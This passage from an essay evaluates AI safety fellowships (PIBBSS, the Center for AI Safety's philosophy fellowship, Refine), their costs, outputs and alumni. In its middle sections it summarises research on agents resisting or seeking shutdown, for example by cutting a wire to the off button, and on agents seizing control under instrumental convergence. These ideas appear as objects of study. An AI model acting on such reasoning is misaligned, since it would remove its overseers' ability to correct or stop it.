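In one group of latents, one for "some of" and another for "all of" were both active on phrases with meanings in between. The text tended to read "many of" when the "some of" latent was stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent was stronger. Another group covered the days of the week. One of its latents looked like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, but in combination with the latent for any particular day, it indicated that there was no space before the word. Other groups seemed to reflect ambiguity,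 such as whether "how" begins a question or expresses a degree. The researchers suggest that such groups could help measure how uncertain a model is about what an instruction means.

The researchers were cautious in their conclusions. Groups became smaller and rarer in larger autoencoders, so some may reflect the autoencoder more than the language model. A small autoencoder might have to combine latents for "red" and "circle", while a larger one has room for a single "red circle" latent. The researchers also picked out the interpretable groups by hand, and most latents still made sense individually. PIBBSS's summary, that the work challenged "basic assumptions", leaves out most of these qualifications.

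Clarke's background plausibly helped, since he had spent years using networks to study how parts of a biological system act together. However, many sciences use the same statistical tools, and the finding does not depend on anything known about cancer. His mentor, Joseph Bloom, had trained the GPT2-Small autoencoders that the project used. Clarke seems to have contributed general scientific skill rather than ideas from his discipline, which is still valuable but not quite what the founders of PIBBSS had in mind.

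Other researchers have since worked on closely related questions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses low co-occurrence as one sign that a new training method produces latents that represent single concepts. *PolySAE* (2026) adds interactions between latents, because a standard autoencoder cannot tell "Starbucks" from a chance co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee". *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how far the separate effects of several latents explain their joint effect. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, they explained it better for the learned latents than for random rotations of the same directions. This is consistent with Clarke's finding that most latents can be understood individually. These papers show that other researchers also considered his question worth studying, but not that his work influenced them.

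### Guillaume Corlouer: a theory of learning put to the test

Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, worked on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how statistical models generalise from data. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Engineers instead train real networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from one setting and adjusts it in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a random batch of data. If the theory holds only for the idealised learner, interpretability researchers can learn much less from it about real networks.

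A model with one parameter, w, illustrates the central idea. Suppose it predicts y = w²(w − 1)x and the correct answer is always zero, apart from random noise. Both w = 0 and w = 1 are perfect solutions, but the prediction changes much more slowly around w = 0 than around w = 1, because its slope with respect to w is zero at w = 0. Solutions like w = 0 are called singular, and ordinary ones like w = 1 are called regular.

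If the learner tolerates an error of 0.01 in the factor that multiplies x, it accepts values of w from 0.99 to 1.01 and from about −0.1 to 0.1. The second range, around the singular solution, is ten times as wide as the first, so a learner that began with no preference assigns that solution about ten times the probability. The tolerance shrinks as data accumulate, and at 0.0001 the singular range is a hundred times as wide as the other. The theory therefore predicts that learners with a lot of data will favour singular solutions.

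Corlouer simulated gradient descent on simple models of this kind, with one or two parameters, and compared its paths with the theory's predictions. According to the abstract that Nora and Dusan quote, the paths matched the predictions when gradient descent escaped from a regular region to a singular one, but seemed not to match when it got stuck in a singular region. Some singular regions affected how fast gradient descent converged and appeared to make it much less likely to escape to another region.

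The one-parameter model suggests why. At a distance of 0.1, the pull towards w = 0 is at least 20 times weaker than the pull towards w = 1, and the random jolts that might knock the process away also fade near w = 0. Gradient descent can therefore stay in whichever singular region it reaches first. A Bayesian learner's probabilities do not depend on a starting point in this way, so with enough data it would settle on the region the theory favours.

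The result comes from models with one or two parameters, so it cannot show how often the theory fails in networks with billions. But it does suggest that the theory's predictions can differ from what the training method does, even in very simple cases. Interpretability researchers were already interested in the theory, so the project tested an idea already in the field rather than bringing in a new one from outside.

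Two fellows in the next cohort worked on related questions. Yevgeny Liokumovich derived further terms in the theory's formula for ranking regions, and Wesley Erickson studied how unusually large random jolts affect gradient descent. The organisers do not say whether either built on Corlouer's results.

### The other projects

Some of the 2023 projects were less mathematical. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, investigated whether groups of language models might develop abilities that a single model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that work out a community's rules by watching who complies and who does not. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm with several properties that decision theorists want, and found one that had many but lacked some important ones.

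The 2024 cohort produced more work that was nearly ready to publish. Magdalena Wache completed a full paper on a mathematical framework for cause and effect at different levels of abstraction. A conference on multi-agent systems accepted Aron Vallinder's study of cooperation among language models as an extended abstract. A mentor quoted in the retrospective called some of that year's interpretability work "a 70th percentile paper". That is good for someone new to a field, though not outstanding, and the organisers presumably quoted one of the better comments.

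### What the organisers counted

The organisers' figures come from different people and measure different things.

| Year | Figure | Who judged it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | At least 6–10 of 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research | Organisers, from their own impressions |
| 2022 | At least 11–15 of 20 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment | Organisers, from their own impressions |
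| 2022 | The fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of 20 | Organisers, largely because many fellows had known little about AI risk |
| 2022 | 8 of 10 mentors called it an equal or better use of their time | Mentors, in a survey that 10 of 14 answered |
| 2023 | Fellows had about three more years of research experience than in 2022 | Organisers, from fellows' backgrounds |
| 2024 | 6 of 8 mentors rated outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher | Mentors, in a survey |

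The most important of these figures for field-building is the 12 fellows whom the organisers thought the programme had counterfactually affected. PIBBSS bases that number mainly on how little contact many fellows had had with AI risk beforehand. This is good evidence that they learned something they would not otherwise have learned that summer, but much weaker evidence that their careers changed. The organisers themselves said it was largely too early to tell.

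The range of 6 to 10 fellows who made interesting progress is also hard to interpret, because the organisers did not say what counted as interesting. They reported that theoretical work on agency, complex systems and digital minds made up slightly more than half of the projects, and that about half of these gained momentum. Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment were more uneven, and their mentors were less excited about them afterwards.

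The mentors' answers are better evidence because mentors saw the work closely. But four of the 14 mentors did not answer in 2022, and if all four had been dissatisfied, the share who thought their time was at least equally well spent would fall from 80% to 57%. In 2024, most mentors rated the fellowship as more useful than their typical work.

The extra three years of experience in 2023 reflect whom PIBBSS admitted, not what the fellowship did for them. Most of the evidence of results in that year's retrospective is quotations from surveys. One fellow had collaborated seriously on research with five people they would not otherwise have worked with, and now felt able to take research questions to about 30 new people. A mentor gave a fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. Such comments show that some people got a great deal out of the programme, but not how typical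 that was, because the organisers chose which ones to print.

### What went wrong

The organisers saw the shortage of published work as the first summer's main shortcoming, and partly blamed it on academics' preference for slow papers over quick forum posts. When a reader of the retrospective asked why it did not link to the research, the organisers replied that much of it was still unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to journals or conferences, others were continuing their projects, and some work had mainly been for the mentor's benefit. There were also worries about releasing potentially dangerous information. The organisers offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation privately with people who assess such projects. These explanations are reasonable, but outsiders still could not check the claim about interesting progress.

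This improved quickly. According to the list of 2023 projects, only one of 18 fellows submitted no written work. Weil's case suggests that fellows can write both papers and forum posts. He spent about six months on a long law article and summarised it in two forum posts. He conceded the problem with warning accidents in the comments on those posts.

The organisers also thought they had not taught enough machine learning to fellows who wanted to apply evolutionary biology or statistical physics to today's AI systems. They planned to add teaching on machine learning algorithms and interpretability. Two years later, fellows were still asking for more technical help with experiments. A few months may be too short to learn a second discipline and produce research in it. Clarke's project suggests that pairing an experienced scientist with a mentor who already has the specialist tools could get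 round this.

### Where the fellows went

Weil, who is still a legal academic, is the clearest example of someone who kept working on AI risk. In February 2026 he spoke at Harvard about strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Harvard College (2026) describes him as an associate professor at Touro and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and says he regularly advises legislators. He also sits on the board of Principles of Intelligence, which runs the fellowship.

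Clarke's profile refers to his cancer research in the past tense, and the undated project page for *Compositionality and Ambiguity* lists him as a PIBBSS research fellow working on sparse autoencoders. Some fellows from 2023 also became PIBBSS research affiliates. These people clearly chose to continue, but because PIBBSS both trained them and provided their positions, their appointments are weaker evidence of whether the rest of the field wants to employ them.

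The organisers believe that Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician, might not otherwise have moved into research that suited him so well. They reported that he planned to keep working with interpretability researchers and might supervise PhD students in AI safety, which would bring more people into the field. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who worked on measurable safety guarantees for AI agents, had begun to set up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. The retrospective credits the fellowship with his postdoctoral offer from a leading university, although its appendix calls the offer informal. These plans and prospects date from the end of the 2024 fellowship and may have changed since.

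Other alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation Epoch, or taught university courses on AI safety. Some joined further training programmes, which shows continued interest but not yet a career. An alumnus of the first cohort helped organise an AI risk workshop at a conference on artificial life, where PIBBSS hoped to find more researchers with relevant knowledge.

None of this shows how often the fellowship led to research or a change of career. The organisers highlighted six of the 12 fellows from 2024 because their results were especially visible, so they cannot be taken as representative of the cohort. A programme with 73 alumni could produce a similar list even if most of them had returned to their old subjects.

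The claim of "over 73 alumni" does not show how many fellows changed careers, because it appears to count everyone who took part, whatever they did afterwards. It would include the journalist Shaun Raviv and a fellow who attended part-time. The total leaves about 23 people for 2025, which would make that the largest of the first four cohorts, unless the total also includes research affiliates.

The organisers' retrospectives on the first three cohorts do not include the number of fellows still working in the field, and they appeared too soon after each summer to show who would stay for several years. However, the 2023 and 2024 retrospectives list all 30 fellows by name, so someone could now look up each of them, including those the organisers did not highlight.

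## The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship of 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, hosted about a dozen philosophers in San Francisco to work on AI safety. They ranged from PhD students to professors. The fellowship lasted seven months, from January to August, more than twice as long as a PIBBSS summer.

PIBBSS takes both philosophers and scientists, but the Center for AI Safety invited only philosophers. Its *About Us* explains that AI safety, like most young fields, was working with poorly defined concepts, and that the Center thought philosophers were the right people to clarify them. For example, researchers worry that an AI system might seek power or resist correction, but experiments alone can't settle what should count as either.

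Choosing fellows from a single discipline probably had practical advantages as well. Philosophers can criticise each other's arguments from the first week because they don't have to learn a colleague's methods. They can also publish this kind of work in philosophy journals, which count when they apply for jobs.

The job advertisement, *Research Fellow* on PhilJobs, did not require experience with AI. It suggested research topics such as how to build systems that behave ethically in a changing world, and invited criticism of the literature on existential risk from AI. Applicants sent a writing sample and a personal statement, and the Center planned to interview some of them and fly selected candidates to San Francisco for a weekend in November 2022. The organisers extended the deadline to 7 October to fit the philosophy job market.

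The advertisement promised seminars, reading groups and help with shaping a project, but did not mention individual mentors. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest lecturers, most of them senior philosophers such as Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan, L.A. Paul and Hilary Greaves. Four were AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

Around the midpoint, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss each other's work. The first draft came out on 20 February, six weeks after the programme began. According to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, the purpose was to get feedback. Asking for drafts is also an easy way to avoid the delays in sharing work that PIBBSS had in its first summer.

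### What it cost

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the grant to February 2023. If the grant had covered the whole cost of the fellowship and nothing else, the cost would have been about $119,000 for each of the 12 fellows, or about $68,000 for each of the 21 papers that the Center counted at the end of the year.

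These figures are rough. The grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to make them fail) and for prizes at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy does not say how much went to each, so the fellowship may have cost less than these figures suggest, or more if the Center added its own money.

The program advertised a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing for each fellow. For 12 fellows, that comes to $960,000, or two-thirds of the program's grant, before travel, daily meals, student fees and staff. If everyone received the full amount, the program cost at least $80,000 per fellow and $46,000 per paper.

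The grant comes to about $17,000 per fellow per month over seven months, compared with roughly $12,000 for PIBBSS by the earlier estimate. Most of the difference is probably pay. The philosophers received over $11,000 a month including housing, while PIBBSS paid $4,000 a month plus help with housing even in 2026. A professor who takes seven months of unpaid leave gives up a lot of salary, so a smaller sum might have attracted only students and people between jobs.

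### Elliott Thornley: why agents resist or seek shutdown

Elliott Thornley was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford whose earlier work was mostly about the moral importance of future generations. The Center for AI Safety lists two papers from his fellowship, *There are no Coherence Theorems* and *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*.

In the shutdown problem, an engineer wants an AI agent to shut down when somebody presses its off button, to make no attempt to prevent or cause the pressing, and to do its job well otherwise. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that these aims are hard to combine.

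The first theorem is about the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that trades shares might be shut down on Monday, run all week and earn $2 million, or run all week and earn $3 million. To be useful, it has to prefer earning $3 million to earning $2 million. The engineer would also like it not to care about shutdown. But if it ranked shutdown equal to earning $2 million and equal to earning $3 million, it would have to rank the two earnings equally, which contradicts the preference that makes it useful. It can therefore rank shutdown equal to at most one of them. If there were ten possible levels of earnings, it would have a preference between shutdown and at least nine of them.

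The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. Transitivity implies that if the agent ranks two outcomes equal to a third, it also ranks them equal to each other. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

The second theorem is about how an agent acts on its preferences. Suppose the agent prefers the $3 million week to shutdown, and can lower the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% by cutting a wire. If nothing else changes, an agent that wants better chances of what it prefers will cut the wire. If it instead expects to earn only $2 million and prefers shutdown to that, it will try to get somebody to press the button.

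The third theorem is about how much the agent will pay for this. Suppose it values money in proportion to the amount, counts shutdown as zero, and receives the $3 million on Friday. Cutting the wire is worth 40% of that, or $1.2 million. An agent that cares about Friday as much as Monday would pay up to $1.2 million on Monday. If it gave Friday a tenth of the weight, it would pay at most $120,000. Engineers can therefore make an agent less willing to interfere with the button by making it impatient, but impatient agents are bad at work that takes time to produce results.

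The theorems show which assumptions a designer might give up to solve the problem, and Thornley thinks completeness is the most promising. An agent with incomplete preferences could lack any preference between a short run and a long one without ranking them equal. People often seem to be like this. Someone who can't decide between two careers usually still can't decide after one of the salaries goes up by $100.

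*There are no Coherence Theorems* had already defended such gaps in an agent's preferences. Alignment researchers often argued that a capable agent must have complete preferences, because otherwise it could end up with something worse than it started with. For example, an agent might prefer A to a slightly worse version of A, but have no preference between either version and B. It might then swap A for B, and B for the worse A. Thornley replied that no theorem makes this unavoidable, since the agent can follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down.

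The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with such gaps still has a reason to close them. In a version of their argument applied to shutdown, a coin toss decides which of two situations the agent will face.

- In the first, it is due for an early shutdown with low earnings, but can switch to a long run with high earnings.
- In the second, it is due for a long run with low earnings, but can switch to an early shutdown with high earnings.

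The agent has no preference between short and long runs, so it may as well leave things alone in both cases. But if it commits beforehand to switching in both, it still has an even chance of a short or a long run, and it earns more either way. It then interferes with its own shutdown, which the gaps in its preferences were meant to prevent.

This is a serious objection, although it applies only to agents that can foresee such situations and commit themselves in advance. Thornley has kept working on the approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* describes his proposal to train agents that have preferences only between "same-length trajectories", or runs that last equally long. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and several colleagues trained simple simulated agents on small grids to pursue a goal well for any given length of run while choosing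 between lengths more or less at random. The experiment is weak evidence about capable systems because the agents were so simple, but it turned an argument about preferences into a training method that engineers can try.

### J. Dmitri Gallow: do random desires lead to power-seeking?

J. Dmitri Gallow, of the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at the Australian Catholic University, examined an argument behind much of the concern about advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had claimed that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself, keep its goals, improve its abilities and acquire resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom took this as a reason to expect that a superintelligent machine would by default cause a catastrophe.

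In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow (2023) used decision theory to work out how a rational agent would choose if its desires were random. The value the agent assigns to each possible outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution. If instrumental convergence is true, some kinds of action should be more likely than others even though nobody knows what the agent wants.

In the simplest case, an agent is no more likely to acquire resources than to switch itself off. Suppose it has three possible actions, including these two, and each leads to one known outcome. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes each action with a probability of one in three.

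Gallow did find three biases in more complicated cases. The first is a bias towards leaving less to chance. Suppose one of the three actions is now a coin toss between two outcomes. The value of the toss is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be extreme than a single draw. The best of three options usually has a fairly extreme value, so the toss is less likely to be the best. If values follow a bell curve, the agent chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the other actions about 35%.

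The second bias is towards keeping present desires. An agent that will later choose among three outcomes can expect to get its current favourite if its desires stay the same, but will pick that outcome only one time in three if new and unrelated desires replace them.

Finally, the agent tends to prefer actions that give it more choices later. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three, there is a 75% chance that its favourite of the four is behind the second door.

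Gallow found a bias towards one item on Bostrom's list, an agent keeping its desires, but no general bias towards the others. An agent with random desires may value a world where it has few resources as highly as one where it has many. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney partially defended the convergence claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He accepted that the claim may often be of little use for prediction, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. But he argued that it is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-total power. As in the example of the doors, suppose that obeying people leads to one outcome, while taking control would let the agent choose among 999 others. If taking control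 is certain to succeed, 99.9% of random sets of desires favour it.

Gallow and Tarsney therefore seem to disagree more about which situations matter than about the mathematics. Catastrophe is a concern mainly when a system might be able to take control, and in those situations the bias towards more choices could be large. But developers do not choose a system's desires at random, so training could make a desire for power much less or much more likely than the model implies.

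### Other challenges to the field's assumptions

The advertisement had asked for criticism, and several fellows provided it. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy questioned the hope that an AI system with the right moral rules would be unlikely to harm people seriously. Deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even if they have good results, seems well suited to this purpose because it is popular and puts so much weight on avoiding harm. D'Alessandro argued that following moral rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be safe. He thought developers should favour safety when it conflicts with those rules.

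Mitchell Barrington, a doctoral student, was more hopeful about rules. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposed training systems never to perform certain acts, however much value those acts might produce. A system that attempts mass murder may have correctly worked out that this is for the best, but its goals are much more likely to have gone badly wrong. An absolute prohibition protects people in both cases. It would also stop a system from replacing humanity with a larger number of other beings for the sake of their welfare.

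The two positions are compatible. D'Alessandro doubted that a complete moral theory would make a system safe, and Barrington wanted a few prohibitions chosen to prevent the worst outcomes. Both positions still depend on whether engineers can make a system follow a rule reliably, which is not a philosophical problem.

Other fellows thought that some systems might be safer than the field assumed. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built around language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, partly because they can keep their beliefs and plans as ordinary text that people can read. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, which the Center for AI Safety lists among his fellowship papers, Goldstein took a different approach to the shutdown problem from Thornley's. He suggested giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal, so that it would do useful work in return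 for being allowed to shut down. If it became too powerful to control, it would probably switch itself off. But the agent might frighten people into shutting it down instead of doing the work.

### Papers, a special issue and a centre in Hong Kong

The Center has published three counts of the cohort's papers: 18 on the fellowship's page, 21 in a review of the year (Center for AI Safety, 2023), and more than 25 in a 2026 announcement. The number presumably grew as fellows finished drafts. Based on the count of 21, the programme produced one paper for every four months of a fellow's time.

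The counts include different kinds of work. Jacqueline Harding, a PhD student at Stanford, published a paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, a leading journal in its field, on what it means for a language model to represent something. She also wrote with D'Alessandro, Robert Long and Nicholas Laskowski about whether language models can replace human participants in research, a question about research methods that has little to do with severe harm from AI. Fellows wrote some of the other papers with people outside the cohort. For example, they wrote a survey of deception by AI systems with Peter Park and members of the Center's staff.

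The Center also wanted to influence philosophers who had not taken part. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded general journal, on AI safety and received over 30 papers. D'Alessandro's paper appeared in the issue. The journal also published Thornley's theorems and Gallow's study, which Gallow retitled *Instrumental Divergence*.

More than 30 submissions is a good result for a subject on which few philosophers were then publishing. However, some of the papers came from the fellows themselves, and a special issue in a good journal gives people a reason to write one paper on its topic, so the total doesn't show how many philosophers had changed field. Anyone who published in the issue now has a paper on AI safety that a philosophy department will count, and later authors can cite and criticise its papers.

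By the end of 2023 the fellows had also started two books and three workshops at leading philosophy conferences. They wrote several newspaper articles and received $50,000 for a workshop to bring conceptual and technical AI safety researchers together.

The fellowship's effect may last longer in Hong Kong. Nathaniel Sharadin, a fellow who was already an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong, set up a workshop there on benchmarks for AI systems, according to the Center. The university's AI & Humanity Lab, which is affiliated with a master's programme in AI, ethics and society, hosted the workshop. The lab's list of 16 visitors for 2023/24 includes Hendrycks and three former fellows, Goldstein, Long and Harding. Goldstein later took a post at the university, and the Center's *Frank Hong* describes Hong, another fellow, as about to start a postdoc there.

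A group of philosophers in one place can teach students and supervise theses more easily than fellows scattered across departments. However, Sharadin worked in Hong Kong before the fellowship, so the university might have built such a group anyway.

### Where the fellows went

Public profiles and papers identify 11 of the roughly 12 fellows. At least four of them published work on AI safety in 2025. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* develops his solution to the shutdown problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) gave other philosophers a survey of approaches to safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* objects to defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems.

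So at least a third of the cohort was still active two years later. Goldstein is very probably a fifth active fellow, which would bring the share to about 40%. His undated Lawfare biography, *Simon Goldstein*, lists AI safety first among his research interests. The true share could be a good deal higher, since there is little evidence about the other fellows.

Long is a borderline case. He worked on possible AI sentience during the fellowship and went on to lead Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems. AI welfare is a different subject from AI safety, which is about harm caused by AI systems, but many of the same people are interested in both.

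Gallow, D'Alessandro, Harding and Laskowski all became affiliates of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which the philosopher Seth Lazar founded at the Australian National University. Laskowski has more recently been thinking about the idea of an artificial moral conscience, according to MINT Lab's page *Nick Laskowski*. An affiliation requires much less commitment than a job, so it shows continued interest but not how much time someone gives to the subject. The Center's profiles of Sharadin, Hong and Barrington give only their positions and plans from around 2023.

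Most of the fellows with known later posts stayed in universities. D'Alessandro became an assistant professor at William & Mary in Virginia, Kirk-Giannini is at Rutgers University–Newark, and Thornley moved to a postdoctoral position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thornley can also bring others into AI safety. In 2025 he led projects for FIG, a programme in which postgraduates spend five to ten hours a week on research.

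Thornley made the clearest change of subject. He wrote in a short profile that his work had so far been mostly about future generations and would from then on be mostly about AI. The fellowship gave Long and Kirk-Giannini time and colleagues, but both had started on the subject earlier. Long had already worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Rutgers University says that Kirk-Giannini turned part of his research towards AI and related technologies while he was a graduate student.

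### No second round for philosophers

When the Center announced the fellowship in 2022, a PhD student who was unsure about taking seven months off that year asked whether it would run again. An organiser replied in the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* that this would depend partly on the results of the first round, and that they would be excited to repeat it the following year if all went well.

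The Center did not repeat the fellowship in that form, but in 2026 it started an AI and Society Fellowship for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations. In its announcement, the Center describes the new programme as building on the success of the philosophy fellowship, which it credits with the papers, the special issue and a forthcoming book from Oxford University Press. It does not explain the three-year gap or the change of disciplines. Poor results are an unlikely reason, unless the Center privately judged them by a different standard.

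The new fellowship ran from 1 June to 21 August, less than half as long as the old one. Academics can fit twelve weeks between teaching years without taking leave, which may help the Center recruit people with permanent posts. The fellowship still required no previous research on AI, but applicants had to propose a project, and the Center preferred people who had already thought about how advanced AI relates to their discipline. The Center was particularly interested in work that could produce results within three to six months. Those selected included Christian Turner, an associate professor of law at the University of Georgia, who planned to work on AI governance.

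## Refine: a programme for new research agendas that was not repeated

Refine looked for people who would approach alignment in ways that nobody had tried, whatever they had studied, whereas PIBBSS and the Center for AI Safety recruited people for what they had learned in other disciplines. Adam Shimi ran Refine from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, a young alignment company in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He called it an incubator, after the programmes for start-up companies. A few weeks after the five participants finished, Shimi wrote in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of them had met the programme's original aim and that he had no plans for a second cohort.

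### The case against learning from a mentor

Refine was for conceptual alignment research, which tries to clarify what the problem is and find solutions. Most newcomers to the field were running experiments instead. Shortly before the programme began, Shimi argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that no existing approach looked like a full solution, so many more people should attack the problem from different angles. He also argued from the history of science that difficult discoveries often come from many partial or mistaken attempts, each of which reveals some of the evidence, rather than from one genius.

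Shimi thought mentoring was one reason new approaches were rare. Almost every programme that trained conceptual researchers relied on established researchers to teach them, and newcomers picked up their mentors' assumptions about the problem. For example, someone who learns about alignment from an interpretability researcher may come to think of it as the problem of reading a model's internals, and never consider approaches that don't depend on doing so.

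He also thought false beliefs about the entry requirements discouraged people. Some believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Those who started anyway struggled to get feedback, because they usually didn't know any researchers and newcomers got almost none on the Alignment Forum. Shimi had probably faced this problem himself, since EA Funds had given him $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent alignment research.

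The people best able to comment on alignment research mostly have research directions of their own, so it is hard for them to give newcomers feedback without also passing on their assumptions. Shimi's solution was a "generalist mentor" who could see the merits and flaws of almost any approach and had no approach of their own to promote. He took this role himself for all five participants, which also saved the time of scarce specialists.

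### How the programme worked

Refine offered about $3,000 a month after tax, similar to what PIBBSS paid that summer, and covered travel and housing. It started in France for administrative reasons and was due to move to Conjecture's London office. Participants did not have to work on the company's research or stay there afterwards.

Refine's cost is uncertain. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for the period, except for 52 whose recipients asked for no public report, and does not mention Refine. One grant gave Jessica Cooper $234,121 to try out a London organisation that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. Shimi said that Refine came partly from a plan for an independent lab with Cooper, so the grant and Refine may be connected. If the whole grant went to Refine, each place cost about $47,000, roughly $10,000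 more than at PIBBSS.

When Shimi first announced the programme, he set aside a month for mapping the field. Participants would discuss the approaches researchers had tried and what each assumed. They would then spend about two months coming up with ideas and testing them, until each participant had an idea that deserved another six months of funding.

By July he had cut the first part to two weeks and changed its subject to the history and philosophy of science, and to how researchers can learn anything about a problem as unusual as alignment. Participants published their first posts after a week of reading, discussion and exercises, according to *Refine's First Blog Post Day*.

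For the rest of the programme, participants were to bring their ideas to Shimi and discuss what each idea assumed, where it failed, and what was interesting about it even if it was wrong. If there was no clear way to improve an idea, the participant would write up what they had learned and start on another. Otherwise they would work on the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi explained in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* that he had mostly postponed making the work clear to others until October. Five established researchers, including John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, had agreed to read the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them.

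### Who took part

Shimi wanted applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for people who keep trying new things until something works. He also wanted them to be curious about subjects that alignment researchers rarely discussed. He thought experience in alignment could help people learn faster but could also limit which ideas seemed sensible to them. Applicants filled in a form and completed a work task, and could expect a decision within about a month.

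He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia, which was unusual in a field where many programmes were American or British. Two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and only one was relatively new to it. Most of the first PIBBSS cohort, by contrast, were new to technical discussions of AI risk.

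### What they wrote

The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum in three months, or five each. This avoided the main problem of the first PIBBSS summer, when fellows shared too little of their work. The posts varied widely. *Refine*, the forum's page about the programme by Ruby and Bagiński, lists one by Chin on whether AI safety could be approached like safety in engineering, and another titled "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". Bricman wrote about tying the internal representations of AI systems to human ones.

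For the first round of posts, Gietelink Oldenziel published a list of posts he would never write. One would have been about Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Since people do disagree, he wanted to collect all the ways the theorem can fail, one of which involves information about who or where you are.

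A thought experiment shows how this could happen. A machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine makes one copy of Anna and puts the copy in one of two rooms at random. If the coin lands tails, the machine makes two copies and puts one in each room. Ben opens a door at random and finds a copy of Anna. He was certain to find one after tails but had only a 50% chance after heads, so he now thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

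The copy might instead reason that she would have existed either way, and that Ben had a 50% chance of opening her door either way, so she learns nothing about the coin from meeting him. She would still think heads and tails equally likely. The two of them can tell each other everything they know and still disagree, because Ben has learned that there is a copy in this room, while she has learned that Ben opened her door in particular. Some philosophers would say that the copy is wrong, and that she should have thought tails more likely before Ben arrived.

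This is an interesting question about reasoning, but its connection to preventing harm from AI is indirect, and the topic was already familiar in the rationalist community. A list of ideas from the first week shows how much freedom the participants had, though it is not a fair sample of the whole programme.

### Zero out of five

By November 2022, two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though Shimi did not think these were radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing one. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. Judging the programme only by its original aim, Shimi scored it zero out of five.

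Shimi had set a target clear enough to show whether Refine met it, and he reported that it had not. Most programmes would have called the same results a success. Three of the five participants were working on their own research ideas, a fourth had found something useful to do for the field, and the fifth still wanted to work in it. All five said in a survey that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, but with so few participants the survey can hardly have been anonymous. Most of them would probably have met the looser standard of "interesting progress" that PIBBSS's organisers used.

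The goal was also extremely hard to reach, because he wanted more people like Wentworth and Kosoy, and the whole field had only a handful. Suppose a programme like Refine gives each participant a 10% chance of founding a radically new approach, which would be an excellent result. A cohort of five would still produce nobody 59% of the time. If the chance were 20%, it would produce nobody 33% of the time. The chance would have to be above about 45% for producing nobody to be really surprising. He also counted only a few weeks after the programme ended, which is very early to judge whether someone will develop a new approach. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind Refine.

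He also reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He acknowledged in a footnote that some participants had already been working on alignment, and that some feedback was negative. He gave more weight to the praise because people in the field are usually so critical. This would be more convincing if he had published both the praise and the criticism, or said whether the five researchers who had agreed to read the work were excited by it.

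### What Shimi would have changed
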